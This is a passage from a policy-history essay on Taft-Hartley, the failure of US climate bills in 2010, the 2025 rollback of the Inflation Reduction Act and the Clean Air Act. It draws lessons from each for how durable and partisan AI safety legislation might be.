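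But the same growth gave the law new opponents. In *Public Opinion, Organized Labor, and the Limits of New Deal Liberalism, 1936–1945*, Eric Schickler and Devin Caughey use rarely studied early polls to argue that a broad public reaction against unions helped end the New Deal's expansion. The reaction was strongest in the South but also divided Northern Democrats. Sit-down strikes were especially unpopular.

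Congress responded while Democrats still controlled both chambers. In 1939 the House voted to investigate the labor board and put Howard Smith, a conservative Virginia Democrat, in charge. His committee accused the board of favoring unions, and in 1940 the House passed his amendments to weaken the Wagner Act, but the Senate did not. In 1943, after coal strikes, Congress overrode Roosevelt's veto to enact a bill by Smith and Senator Tom Connally of Texas, another Democrat, that restricted wartime strikes. Caughey considers that law fairly ineffective, but its passage showed that a Democratic Congress would override a Democratic president to restrain unions.

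More than five million workers went on strike in the year after the Second World War ended, in the largest strike wave in American history. In 1946 Congress passed the Case bill, which would have further limited unions. Truman vetoed it, and the House, still under Democratic control, came within five votes of overriding the veto. That November Republicans won majorities in both chambers for the first time since the 1920s.

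### What Taft-Hartley changed

Senator Robert Taft of Ohio and Representative Fred Hartley of New Jersey, both Republicans, amended the Wagner Act instead of repealing it. The original law had restricted only employers, and Taft and Hartley added a list of things unions could not do.

| Under the Wagner Act | After Taft-Hartley |
|---|---|
| Workers could form unions, bargain and strike | Still true, with an added right to refuse to take part |
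| Employers could not punish union members or refuse to bargain | Still true, but employers had more freedom to argue against unions |
| A union with majority support bargained for everyone | Still true, but workers could also vote the union out |
| A contract could limit hiring to union members (the closed shop) | Illegal |
| A contract could make new workers join the union after hiring (the union shop) | Legal, unless a state banned it |
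| Foremen could form unions under the board's protection | No protection for foremen |
| Unions could press other companies to stop dealing with an employer | Mostly illegal |
| The board had three members | Five members, and a separate general counsel who decides which cases to bring |

Taft-Hartley also let the president ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days if it threatened a national emergency. Unions could use the board only if their officers swore they were not communists, a requirement Congress later dropped. According to The American Prospect, the act also widened the definitions of farm and domestic work, so the 1935 exclusions covered more people.

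The provision that let states pass what supporters call right-to-work laws probably mattered most in the long run. Under these laws, nobody has to join or pay a union to keep a job. Most Southern states adopted them, and about half of all states now have one. States had much less freedom to help unions, because the courts have generally held that federal labor law preempts state rules on the same subjects. An AI law could be lopsided in the same way if it stopped states from adding safety duties but let them exempt local companies from federal ones.

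Unions still represented about a third of American workers in the mid-1950s, several years after Taft-Hartley passed. By 2024 only about 6% of private-sector workers belonged to a union, though the loss of factory jobs and stronger resistance from employers also contributed to that decline. Some of the Wagner Act's weakness dates from 1935, because it never gave the labor board the power to fine employers for firing union supporters.

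### The votes to override Truman

Truman vetoed the bill on June 20, 1947. The House overrode him the same day, and the Senate followed three days later.

| Chamber | Republicans | Democrats | Total | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 225–11 | 106–71 | 331–83 | 276 |
| Senate | 48–3 | 20–22 | 68–25 | 62 |

The House total includes one no vote from a member of the American Labor Party. Republicans alone were 51 votes short of an override in the House and 14 short in the Senate. Democrats supplied twice the votes needed to make up the difference in the House, and six more than needed in the Senate.

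Caughey counts 17 Southerners among the 20 Democratic senators who voted to override Truman's veto. Only four Southern senators voted to sustain it. Saving the veto would have taken seven switched votes, though Caughey puts the number at five. Most of the nearly indifferent senators were Southern Democrats, so defenders of the Wagner Act would have had to win several of them back.

Taft-Hartley was also bipartisan by the measure applied to the Wagner Act. Nearly all Republicans supported it, along with three-fifths of House Democrats and almost half of Senate Democrats. Its main provisions have lasted almost 80 years, while Congress rewrote the Wagner Act after only 12. Since the Wagner Act also had bipartisan support in the Senate, support from both parties at passage can't explain why Taft-Hartley lasted so much better.

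### Why Southern Democrats changed sides

In a 1993 article, Ira Katznelson, Kim Geiger and Daniel Kryder called the South's power in Congress during these years a "Southern veto". Southern Democrats could pass a bill with the rest of their party or defeat it with Republicans. Katznelson and Mulroy tested this idea in *Was the South Pivotal?* on more than 4,400 votes from 1933 to 1952. They counted Southern Democrats as pivotal when Republicans and non-Southern Democrats did not supply enough yes votes to win and there were enough Southerners to change the result.

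They found that labor split the Democratic Party more than any other issue. In the House, Southern Democrats voted more like Republicans than like other Democrats on 71% of labor votes in 1937–38 and 90% in 1939–40. When Southern Democrats sided with Republicans on labor between 1937 and 1946, their votes were pivotal 87% of the time in the House. In the Senate, where the break came later, their votes were pivotal 93% of the time in 1945–46.

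Sean Farhang and Katznelson explain this shift mainly by race. They argue that Southern members treated labor laws as ordinary party business in the 1930s but came to see them as a threat to segregation during the 1940s, because unions were growing in the South and some were organizing Black and white workers together. Katznelson and Mulroy add that the war made both organized labor and Black Americans more assertive.

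Caughey accepts much of this but thinks it leaves too much out. Republicans and rural voters outside the South became more hostile to unions at the same time, and neither group was protecting Southern segregation. Southern Democrats were also becoming more conservative on economic questions generally, and this showed first on labor.

Caughey also disagrees with Farhang and Katznelson about whom Southern members of Congress represented. Farhang and Katznelson assume that these members mainly served the region's economic and political elite, because most Black Southerners and many poor whites could not vote. Caughey's evidence from polls and primary elections suggests that they also followed ordinary white voters, who were turning against unions.

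Lyndon Johnson, then a young congressman from Texas, is Caughey's best example. Johnson supported the federal minimum wage in 1938. That year another Texas liberal, Maury Maverick, lost his primary, and Johnson concluded, "There's nothing more useless than a dead liberal." In 1947 he voted for Taft-Hartley, and the next year he won a Senate primary by 87 votes. Caughey told the news site Phys.org that the change Johnson represented "basically set the limits of the New Deal" (*Why the 'solid South' of midcentury US politics was not so solid*, 2018).

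If Southern Democrats broke with their party mainly to protect segregation, their defection has little bearing on AI safety, because Democrats in 2026 have no comparable bloc. If they were also responding to voters who disliked strikes, the danger is more general, because members of Congress may support a regulation while its drawbacks are hypothetical and abandon it once constituents complain.

### Attempts to restore the 1935 terms

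Democrats won back Congress in 1948, and Truman kept the presidency after campaigning to repeal Taft-Hartley. According to Caughey, Truman's aides quietly supported a compromise bill that would have restored the closed shop but kept several other parts of the law. Some strong supporters of labor held out for a better bill. The House rejected the compromise 211 to 183 in 1949, and Caughey thinks unions never had as good a chance again. In 1959 another Democratic Congress added new rules on unions' internal affairs and tightened the limits on boycotts and picketing.

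President Johnson made the next serious attempt in 1965, when he asked Congress to repeal the provision that allowed state right-to-work laws. He had voted for that provision in 1947. The House voted for repeal, 221 to 203. In the Senate, the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, led a filibuster that stopped the bill in 1965 and again in 1966, when the best vote to end debate was 51 to 48. Ending debate then required a two-thirds vote, which the 68 Democrats could have reached if they had all voted together.

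President Carter's labor bill of 1977 was more modest. It would have sped up union elections and raised penalties for employers who broke the law, but left right-to-work laws alone. The House passed it by 257 to 163. By then cloture took 60 votes, and Democrats had 61 senators. Supporters tried six times in June 1978 to end a filibuster and never got more than 58 votes. Southern Democrats were again among the opponents.

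In 2009 unions wanted a law that would let workers form a union by signing cards, even if their employer demanded an election. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of that year and the next, but several Democratic senators objected. Sponsors dropped the card provision but still lacked the votes, so the bill never reached the Senate floor.

The latest attempt, the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act, would go furthest toward restoring the 1935 terms. It would let unions collect fees from the workers they represent, even in right-to-work states, and impose fines on employers who break the law. The House passed it in 2020 and again in 2021, when the vote was 225 to 206 with five Republicans in favor. The Senate never voted on it. Democrats had only 50 seats in 2021, and three of their senators would not cosponsor the bill.

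### The labor board since 2025

The rights that survived Taft-Hartley depend on a working board, because workers generally can't sue under the Wagner Act themselves. In January 2025, President Trump fired board member Gwynne Wilcox before her term ended. The law allows a president to remove a member only for "neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", as Barnes & Thornburg's *Trump v. Slaughter* notes, and Trump gave no such reason. Her removal left two members, one fewer than the board needs to decide cases.

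A district court ordered her return, but in May 2025 the Supreme Court let the removal stand while the case continued. *US Supreme Court denies interim reinstatement of National Labor Relations Board member* (Boyle, 2025) described the board as largely inactive for lack of a quorum. Regional offices could still investigate charges and hold elections. But Proskauer's *Removable at Will* explains that without a quorum the board could not rule on appeals from its administrative law judges, so those cases stalled indefinitely. An employer who lost before a judge could therefore delay a final ruling by appealing.

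In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on removing board members were unconstitutional. The Senate was then close to confirming two Trump nominees who would restore the board's quorum, according to The National Law Review. The board had a quorum again by the summer of 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Supreme Court Decision May Cement Presidential Control Over the NLRB*.

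The Supreme Court went further on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission. It ruled 6 to 3 that Congress generally cannot stop the president from firing the leaders of agencies that carry out federal law. The decision overruled a precedent that the Court had set a few weeks before Roosevelt signed the Wagner Act. Proskauer's *What the Supreme Court's Slaughter Decision Means for the NLRB* predicts that labor board members will lose their protection too, though the Court has not yet ruled directly on theirs.

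This is a serious problem for an independent AI regulator, such as the agency Abdul El-Sayed has proposed. Congress could call the agency independent, but a hostile president could probably fire its leaders. If the agency needed a quorum to make decisions, the president could then halt them by leaving seats empty. Congress could reduce the danger by allowing states or injured people to enforce an AI law in court.

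### Change of power or a divided party?

Both the 1946 election and the split among Democrats were necessary for Taft-Hartley. The old Congress fell just short of overriding Truman's veto of the Case bill. Republicans then gained 55 House seats and 13 Senate seats, which gave the new Congress enough votes to override him. But the override would have failed by a wide margin if Southern Democrats had voted with the rest of their party.

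The 1946 election largely explains when Congress cut back the Wagner Act, but divisions among Democrats explain why the cuts went so deep and lasted so long. Democrats were already helping to restrict unions in 1943, when they controlled Congress and the White House. From 1955 they held both chambers of Congress for 26 years without undoing the central changes of 1947. In 1966 and 1978 they had enough senators to end a filibuster on their own, but too many of them refused both times.

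The board was paralyzed in 2025 without any Democrat defecting, because a new president could stop its decisions by firing one person. Neither party unity nor a filibuster can protect a law against firings like that.

The labor record suggests that owning AI safety as an issue may not keep a party united on it. Labor was plainly a Democratic issue by 1947, yet 126 Democrats in Congress voted to override a Democratic president's veto of Taft-Hartley. Democrats might divide similarly over AI if an official halted a model that hospitals and employers in their districts relied on.

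## Why did climate legislation fail in 2010, and why was the 2022 law cut back?

The 2010 climate bill failed because Democrats were divided over limits on carbon emissions, and the Republican senators who might have supplied the missing votes had left the Senate or stopped cooperating. Democratic ownership of the issue probably made Republicans harder to win over, but it was not the main cause. In 2022 Democrats alone passed a law that relied mostly on subsidies. Republicans cut it back three years later through reconciliation, the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it, even though most of the new factory investment had gone to Republican districts.

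### Climate votes from 1997 to 2010

Democrats and Republicans once agreed that the United States should not act alone on climate change. In July 1997, as diplomats prepared the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any agreement that bound rich countries without also binding poorer ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The resolution's main sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. President Clinton's administration signed the treaty anyway but never sent it to the Senate.

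A few senators from both parties then proposed binding limits through cap and trade. The government caps total emissions and issues permits up to that amount, which companies can buy and sell. Suppose two power plants emit 100 tons each and receive 80 permits each. One can cut emissions for $10 a ton and the other for $50. If each has to cut 20 tons itself, the total cost is $1,200. If they can trade, the first plant cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second.

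The table shows how many members broke with most of their party.

| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor of limits | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, October 2003: McCain-Lieberman bill | Failed 43–55 | 6 | 10 |
| Senate, June 2005: revised McCain-Lieberman bill | Failed 38–60 | 6 | 11 |
| Senate, June 2008: end debate on the Lieberman-Warner bill | Failed 48–36, with 60 needed | 7 | 4 |
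| House, June 2009: Waxman-Markey bill | Passed 219–212 | 8 | 44 |
| Senate, June 2010: overturn the federal finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous | Failed 47–53 | 0 | 6 |

Even in 2003 the vote roughly followed party lines, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). Support fell in 2005 partly because some Democrats disliked the nuclear power subsidies the sponsors had added, according to Salon's *While world burns, Democrats say no to nukes* (2005). On the day the 2005 bill failed, the Senate also adopted a nonbinding resolution endorsing mandatory limits, after a motion to kill it lost 44 to 53, as LCV's *Global Warming* recounts. Several senators evidently supported limits in principle but rejected the bill that would have imposed them.

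The 2008 votes also made support look stronger than it was. Republicans voted 32 to 13 to take up the Lieberman-Warner bill, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 141*, but days later only seven of them voted to end debate on it. Six absent senators, including Barack Obama and John McCain, said they would have voted yes, so the sponsors claimed 54 supporters (Grist's *An inhospitable climate*). But The Washington Times (2008) reported that ten Democrats, some of whom had voted to advance the bill, warned that it would fail again unless it protected industries in their states. President Bush had promised a veto, according to PBS (2008), so a yes vote was unlikely to produce a law.

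### The end of the 2009 bill

Henry Waxman and Ed Markey's climate bill, which passed the House, would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Democrats voted 211 to 44 in favor and Republicans 168 to 8 against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. The bill would have failed if the eight Republicans had voted against it. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) reported that those eight came mainly from coastal states, while the Democratic opponents mostly represented farming areas and states that relied on coal.

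Senate Democrats had the same regional problem. In June 2010, six of them joined every Republican in trying to overturn the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, according to AIP's *Quotes From the Senate Floor* (2010). If those six had also opposed an emissions cap, the other 53 members of the Democratic caucus would have needed seven Republicans to end a filibuster.

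Seven Republicans had voted to end debate on a climate bill in 2008, but by 2010 only Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe were still in the Senate. Democrats had won four of the other five seats in the 2008 election. Those four new Democrats were likely votes for a climate bill, but they replaced Republicans who might also have supported one, so the larger Democratic majority helped the bill less than it seemed to. Brian Fitzpatrick's defeat in the 2026 midterms may have had a similar effect on AI safety.

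Republicans who stayed also pulled back. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina helped negotiate a Senate bill, then withdrew in a dispute over immigration. McCain faced a primary challenge from a conservative talk-show host. In July 2010 the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

### Politicians divided before voters

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, scores members of Congress on their votes. Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) uses those scores to measure the gap between the parties, which was 13.5 points in 1980, 29 in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Voters diverged later. The gap between Democrats and Republicans over the threat of climate change was about 25 points in 2001 and had doubled by 2010, according to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013).

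As late as 2007, public concern was rising in both parties. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007, soon after Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* won two Oscars. Concern then fell, and skepticism grew fastest among Republicans. Skocpol largely blames conservative media. She cites Frederick Mayer's finding that Fox News ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007, and began to present climate science largely as a hoax. The timing fits her explanation, but Fox's viewers were already conservative and heard similar arguments from Republican politicians.

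Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins tried to separate these influences using a quarterly measure of public concern. Severe weather and scientific news had no significant effect, and the economy had a modest one. Politicians' words and actions mattered most. Republican votes against environmental bills were associated with falling concern, and Democratic warnings with rising concern. That seems to contradict Merkley and Stecula's finding of a Republican backlash against Democratic messages. Both could be right, because Brulle and his colleagues measured the public as a whole, and overall concern may have risen because Democratic warnings alarmed Democrats more than they put off Republicans.

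Organized opposition to climate science also grew before voters split along party lines. Of 141 English-language books published between 1972 and 2005 that questioned environmental problems, 130 had ties to conservative think tanks, and the number of such books rose sharply in the 1990s. Brulle estimates that opponents spent considerably less than environmental groups but devoted nearly all their money to politics and public opinion. AI companies might not have to outspend safety groups to make AI safety partisan.

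Skocpol gives too much weight to the collapse of McCain's LCV scores in 2007 and 2008, which she treats as a sign that he had abandoned the cause. The LCV counts an absence as a vote against the environment, and McCain missed most votes while he was running for president. He still supported a cap on emissions during that campaign.

### An insider bargain

Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that supporters of the climate bill chose a strategy that no longer suited Congress. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental groups, published a detailed plan in January 2009. It expected business support to win enough Republican votes, as it had for earlier environmental laws. The coalition's allies paid for polls and television ads about "green jobs" but built no strong organization in the states. Opponents told families that the legislation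 would raise their bills and eliminate jobs. In the summer of 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at public meetings across the country.

She contrasts this with the campaign for health reform, which had a national network of unions and community groups that kept pressing Democrats when the bill was in trouble. She recommends that the next attempt return most of the money from carbon permits or taxes to the public in annual checks, so that voters can see what they gain and a broad movement has something to defend.

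Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, which belonged to the coalition, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He says environmental groups did seek allies among unions, churches and veterans, but had little time and did it badly. In his view, the business coalition was the main reason the bill passed the House. He blames Obama for putting health care first and the oil industry for fighting the bill in earnest after the House vote.

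David Roberts, also in Grist, found a more basic flaw in the comparison. Health reform needed only Democratic votes, so its network just had to keep the party together. A carbon cap needed Republicans because some Democrats from coal and oil states would never vote for one. Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* (2013) raises a related doubt about whether a movement of mostly liberal activists would change Republicans' minds if Republicans are so hostile to environmental rules.

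This objection is strong but incomplete. A wider movement might have reassured nervous Democrats, and 44 Democrats had voted no in the House. But Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, had already sponsored a version of the bill that returned money to the public. Roberts argued in *Is cap and trade to blame for the death of the climate bill* (Grist, 2010) that competing proposals like theirs mostly set the bill's supporters against one another and gave wavering senators an excuse. Democrats now have several competing plans for AI safety, and Cantwell is again among the sponsors.

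The recession is a less convincing explanation. Skocpol notes that the House passed the climate bill, and Congress passed health reform, during the same downturn. But the recession may have hurt the climate bill more than health reform, because a carbon cap threatened to raise energy prices when many people had lost their jobs, while health reform offered people a benefit.

### Would 51 votes have been enough?

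The blogger Joe Romm writes in Grist that not using reconciliation was almost certainly the biggest strategic mistake. He describes a March 2009 meeting, recounted in Pooley's book *The Climate War*, at which Reid said he might pass the bill through reconciliation, with 51 votes. Jim Rogers, the head of the utility Duke Energy, and Fred Krupp of the Environmental Defense Fund persuaded him not to. Pooley writes that Rogers saw the 60-vote threshold as "his insurance that the bill would meet his specifications". AI companies that say they want regulation might prefer a bipartisan bill for the same reason.

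On April 1, 2009, the Senate voted 67 to 31 to bar the use of reconciliation to pass cap and trade. All 41 Republicans voted for the ban, along with 26 of the 55 Democrats who voted, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 126*. The Washington Times (2009) attributed the split among Democrats to fear that coal states would suffer. Talking Points Memo's *No Reconciliation for Climate Change Legislation* pointed out that the ban applied only to that year's budget resolution, so Democrats could have tried again. But Skocpol, in *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, takes the vote as evidence that many of them did not want a majority vote on a bill that would hurt them at home.

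Some of the 26 may have objected only to the procedure, so the vote does not prove that all of them would have opposed a climate bill. Still, Democrats could have passed one under reconciliation only if no more than eight or nine of their members voted against it. The Byrd rule might also have removed parts of the bill, though selling permits would have raised substantial revenue. The filibuster made a difficult bill much harder to pass, but even 51 votes were never assured.

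### Carbon interests in both parties

Matto Mildenberger's *Carbon Captured* (2020), a comparison of climate politics in the United States, Norway and Australia, explains why Democrats were so divided. It describes a pattern of "double representation", in which companies that depend on fossil fuels influence conservative parties through business groups while their workers influence parties of the left through industrial unions. Whichever party governs, people who would lose from a carbon limit have allies inside it who can block a policy or demand that somebody else pay for it.

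Double representation fits the American record. The miners' union opposed the Kyoto treaty alongside coal companies. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat in the House, spent years protecting carmakers from tighter fuel standards. Waxman had to take the chairmanship of the Energy and Commerce Committee from Dingell in 2008 before he could write his bill.

AI developers employ fewer people and are based in fewer states than fossil fuel companies, so an audit law should divide Democrats less. But the industry is gaining similar local support, because construction unions want the work of building data centers and local officials want the tax revenue.

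Under some of these explanations, Democratic ownership of the climate issue helped cause the bill's failure. Republican leaders decided in 2009 that they would get no credit for cooperating with Obama, and Gore's prominence may have made Republican voters more suspicious of climate science. A campaign less closely identified with Democrats might have avoided some of that resistance. But much of the resistance had nothing to do with which party owned the issue, since Republicans fought Obama's stimulus and health plans in the same way.

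Other explanations treat Democratic ownership of the environment as partly a result of the parties' split. If conservative donors and think tanks pushed Republican politicians away from environmental laws, Democrats were left as the only party willing to act. The gap between the parties in Congress more than doubled in the 1990s, before most voters had taken sides, which supports this view. It isn't proof, because Gore was vice president for most of that decade and the LCV scores cover every kind of environmental vote. But Egan's polls show that Democrats already owned the environment in the 1970s, and the parties in Congress were still close together in 1980, so ownership alone did not drive them apart.

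Regional costs and the 60-vote rule would have hurt the bill whichever party owned the issue. The climate case is therefore weaker evidence against Democratic ownership of AI safety than people often assume. It better illustrates the danger of industry opposition, which Democrats can't prevent by staying quiet.

### Subsidies in place of limits

By 2021 Democrats again held the presidency and both chambers, but with only 50 senators. They had to use reconciliation, so they could not order utilities to use clean power. Instead they designed a $150 billion program to pay utilities that added clean power quickly and charge those that fell behind. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, refused to support the program, and Democrats dropped it.

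What remained became the Inflation Reduction Act. It passed the Senate 51 to 50 in August 2022, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, and the House 220 to 207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. The law offered about $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so the cost could grow with demand. The law's main penalty was a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations.

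The switch to subsidies eased the conflict that Mildenberger describes, because it placed few burdens on coal and oil producers and paid some of them to capture carbon. It also gave Republican areas a stake in the law. By several counts, roughly three-quarters of the new factory investment that companies announced went to districts with Republican representatives, which had cheap land and low labor costs. This looked like the policy feedback that Eric Patashnik thinks makes a reform last.

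### The 2025 cuts

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter, organized by Andrew Garbarino of New York, asking their party to keep the credits. Four Republican senators (Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Jerry Moran and Thom Tillis) sent a similar letter in April.

Almost all of them then voted for Trump's tax and spending bill. Only two House Republicans, Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie of Kentucky, voted against the final version on July 3. Garbarino voted for it. In the Senate, Murkowski, Curtis and Moran voted for the bill, while Tillis voted against it, mainly because of its Medicaid cuts.

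| Part of the 2022 law | After July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Credits for buying electric cars | Ended in September 2025 |
| Credits for rooftop solar and home efficiency | Ended in December 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar farms | Only for projects begun by July 4, 2026, or running by the end of 2027 |
| Credits for new nuclear, geothermal and battery projects | Full value for projects begun by the end of 2033, with new limits on Chinese involvement |
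| Credits for making clean-energy parts | Mostly kept, but wind parts lose them after 2027 |
| Credits for capturing carbon | Kept |
| Methane fee | Postponed to 2034 |

The defenders won some concessions. The House had wanted to give wind and solar developers only 60 days to start construction, and the Senate gave them a year. Senators also removed a proposed tax on wind and solar projects. But the defenders saved few of the credits that Trump most disliked. The credits that remained were mainly for technologies that Republicans had long supported, such as nuclear power and carbon capture. Cost mattered too, because ending the credits for cars, wind and solar helped pay for tax cuts.

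Local investment protected the law less than its sponsors had hoped. Many of the factories were still planned or under construction in 2025, so not many workers depended on them. The companies that benefited could also ask for a slower phase-out, while the millions of people insured through the Affordable Care Act in 2017 had no similar fallback. Republicans who disliked these cuts faced the same pressure to vote for the whole bill as those who disliked the Medicaid cuts. Grants for AI safety testing might likewise bring jobs to Republican districts without winning their representatives' votes.

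### Federal rules

After the 2010 defeat, Obama turned to the Clean Air Act, a much older law that both parties had supported. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under it. In December 2009 the EPA formally found that these gases endanger public health, which obliged it to limit emissions from new cars and gave it a basis for other rules.

Those rules have depended on who was president and on the courts. Obama's plan to cut power plant emissions never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. Trump's first administration repealed it, and the Court ruled 6 to 3 in 2022 that the EPA had lacked authority for the plan's broadest part. Power companies still met the plan's 2030 emissions target years early, mostly because gas, wind and solar had become cheaper than coal. The limits on car emissions did take effect, but Trump loosened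 them in 2020 and President Biden tightened them again.

In February 2026 the EPA revoked the 2009 finding and, with it, all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. It argued that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate cars and trucks to address global climate change. States and environmental groups sued. If the courts accept the EPA's argument, a future president could not restore the limits without a new law from Congress.

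The Clean Air Act had bipartisan support, but that did not protect a use of the law that one party later rejected. A hostile president could likewise claim that an AI law never authorized the rules an agency wrote under it.

### State climate laws

States kept acting after Congress failed. Roberts counted 29 states with some kind of renewable energy standard in 2013 and advised activists to defend the standards, because each one created local supporters. In California, a Democratic legislature passed the state's main climate law in 2006, and a Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, signed it. The state's cap-and-trade market opened in 2012. Eight Republican legislators helped extend it in 2017, and their leader in the Assembly, Chad Mayes, lost his post soon afterward. In 2025 the state extended the market again, to 2045.

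Washington State's Democrats passed a similar program with little Republican help. Opponents tried to repeal it by ballot measure in 2024, but 62% of voters chose to keep it. But in 2025 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, settled a budget dispute with Republicans by giving up the state's plan to join a regional carbon market.

Federal officials have also attacked state policies. In April 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state climate laws, eight months before he gave it a similar order on AI. In June he signed resolutions that canceled California's permission to set its own vehicle rules, including one that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Republicans had used the Congressional Review Act to pass the resolutions, although the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the act did not apply. In the House, 35 Democrats voted with Republicans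 to cancel the 2035 rule.

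## What has elite bipartisan consensus produced, and has it lasted?

Agreement between the leaders of both parties produced the Clean Air Act, one of the strongest and most durable regulatory laws in the United States. It also produced an education law that both parties abandoned within 14 years, and a law on TikTok that the president declined to enforce for a year. All three passed with more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so the size of the majority can't explain why they turned out so differently.

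| Law | House | Senate | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1970 | 374–1 | 73–0 | Still in force, though Congress postponed the deadlines for cars |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | 401–25 | 89–10 | Still in force, though Trump has exempted dozens of coal plants from some limits |
| No Child Left Behind Act, 2001 | 381–41 | 87–10 | Congress replaced it in 2015 |
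| TikTok law, 2024 | 360–58 | 79–18 | Trump suspended enforcement, then approved a disputed sale |

### Clean air in 1970

The 1970 Clean Air Act amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on common air pollutants at levels that protect health. States had to plan how to meet them, and carmakers had to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90% in about five years. Citizens could sue polluters, or the EPA if it failed to do something the law required.

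Senators did much of the drafting quietly. Gardiner (2020) describes Democrats and Republicans who spent months in committee rooms listening to one another and joking across party lines. But voters were paying close attention. Time (1970) called the Senate bill "a remarkable reflection of public anger against dirty air" and noted that even Robert Griffin of Michigan, a firm ally of the car industry, voted for it.

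The two parties were also competing for the credit. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Maine Democrat who sponsored the bill, was a likely candidate for president in 1972, and President Nixon tried to look greener than Muskie, according to Salon's *Nixon's environmental bandwagon* (2016). The legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985 that this rivalry led each man to propose stricter measures than the other, until the law was tougher than either had first proposed. Nixon considered a veto because of Muskie's rules for carmakers. His aides persuaded him to sign and seek changes later, according to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020).

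So the 1970 law better supports having both parties compete to own AI safety, and it is a poor model for keeping the issue out of party competition.

Carmakers did get Congress to postpone the deadlines more than once, including in the 1977 amendments. The full limit on hydrocarbons took effect only with 1980 models, five years late, but it was still the 90% cut that Congress had ordered.

### The closed-door deal of 1990

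Congress then deadlocked over clean air for 13 years. President George H. W. Bush sent it a new proposal in 1989, and a Senate committee approved a strong bill by 15 to 1. George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, doubted that he could end a filibuster against it. On February 1, 1990, senators from both parties began a month of private talks with administration officials, according to a chronology the EPA (1990) published when Bush signed the law. The Senate passed the resulting bill in April, with 39 of 45 Republicans and 50 of 55 Democrats voting for it (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 55*).

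Environmental groups thought the negotiators had conceded too much in the private talks. The League of Conservation Voters complained in *Controlling Smog* (1990) that the negotiators had left parts of the smog program weaker than existing law. The negotiators also delayed the first round of new car limits and made the second conditional, according to the group's *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel* (1990). The environmentalists' side lost Senate votes on these two subjects by 46 to 53 and 46 to 52. In open debate, however, senators added a cleaner-gasoline rule that the oil industry opposed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990).

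The deal was still strong. It required power plants to cut emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by about half, and let them trade permits to keep the cost down. The administration expected the Senate bill to cost $20 billion a year on top of the $33 billion the country was already spending. Robert Byrd's amendment to compensate coal miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote.

### Evidence that the air got cleaner

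The EPA reports that emissions of six common pollutants fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, while the economy more than tripled. Some of that decline would have happened anyway as factories modernized or closed. To better isolate the effect of the 1970 Clean Air Act, the economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone compared counties that broke the new federal limits, and so had to clean up, with counties that met them. Particle pollution and infant deaths both fell faster in the counties that had to clean up. They estimated that the law prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972.

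Evaluating the 1990 amendments, Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins found that sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, even as the plants burned more coal. Schmalensee had advised Bush on the plan, so he was not a neutral judge. But he and Stavins attribute part of the drop to cheaper rail freight, which let plants far from the western mines buy low-sulfur coal.

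### Attempts to weaken the Clean Air Act

Congress has repealed little of the Clean Air Act. One exception was a 1990 requirement that large employers in the smoggiest areas get their workers to drive alone less often. Commuters and employers hated it, and Congress made it voluntary in 1995. A broader attempt failed in 2005, when a Senate committee split 9–9 on President George W. Bush's bill to loosen rules for power plants. Lincoln Chafee, a Republican whose father had introduced the first President Bush's clean air bill in the Senate, voted against it.

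House Republicans tried again in January 2026, when a committee approved bills that would have the EPA review its air quality limits every ten years instead of every five, and let more plants upgrade without a new permit. *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* (Cress, 2026) called them potentially the most significant changes to the Clean Air Act since 1990. Congress has not substantially updated the law since then, which is one reason using it to regulate greenhouse gases has been so easy to attack.

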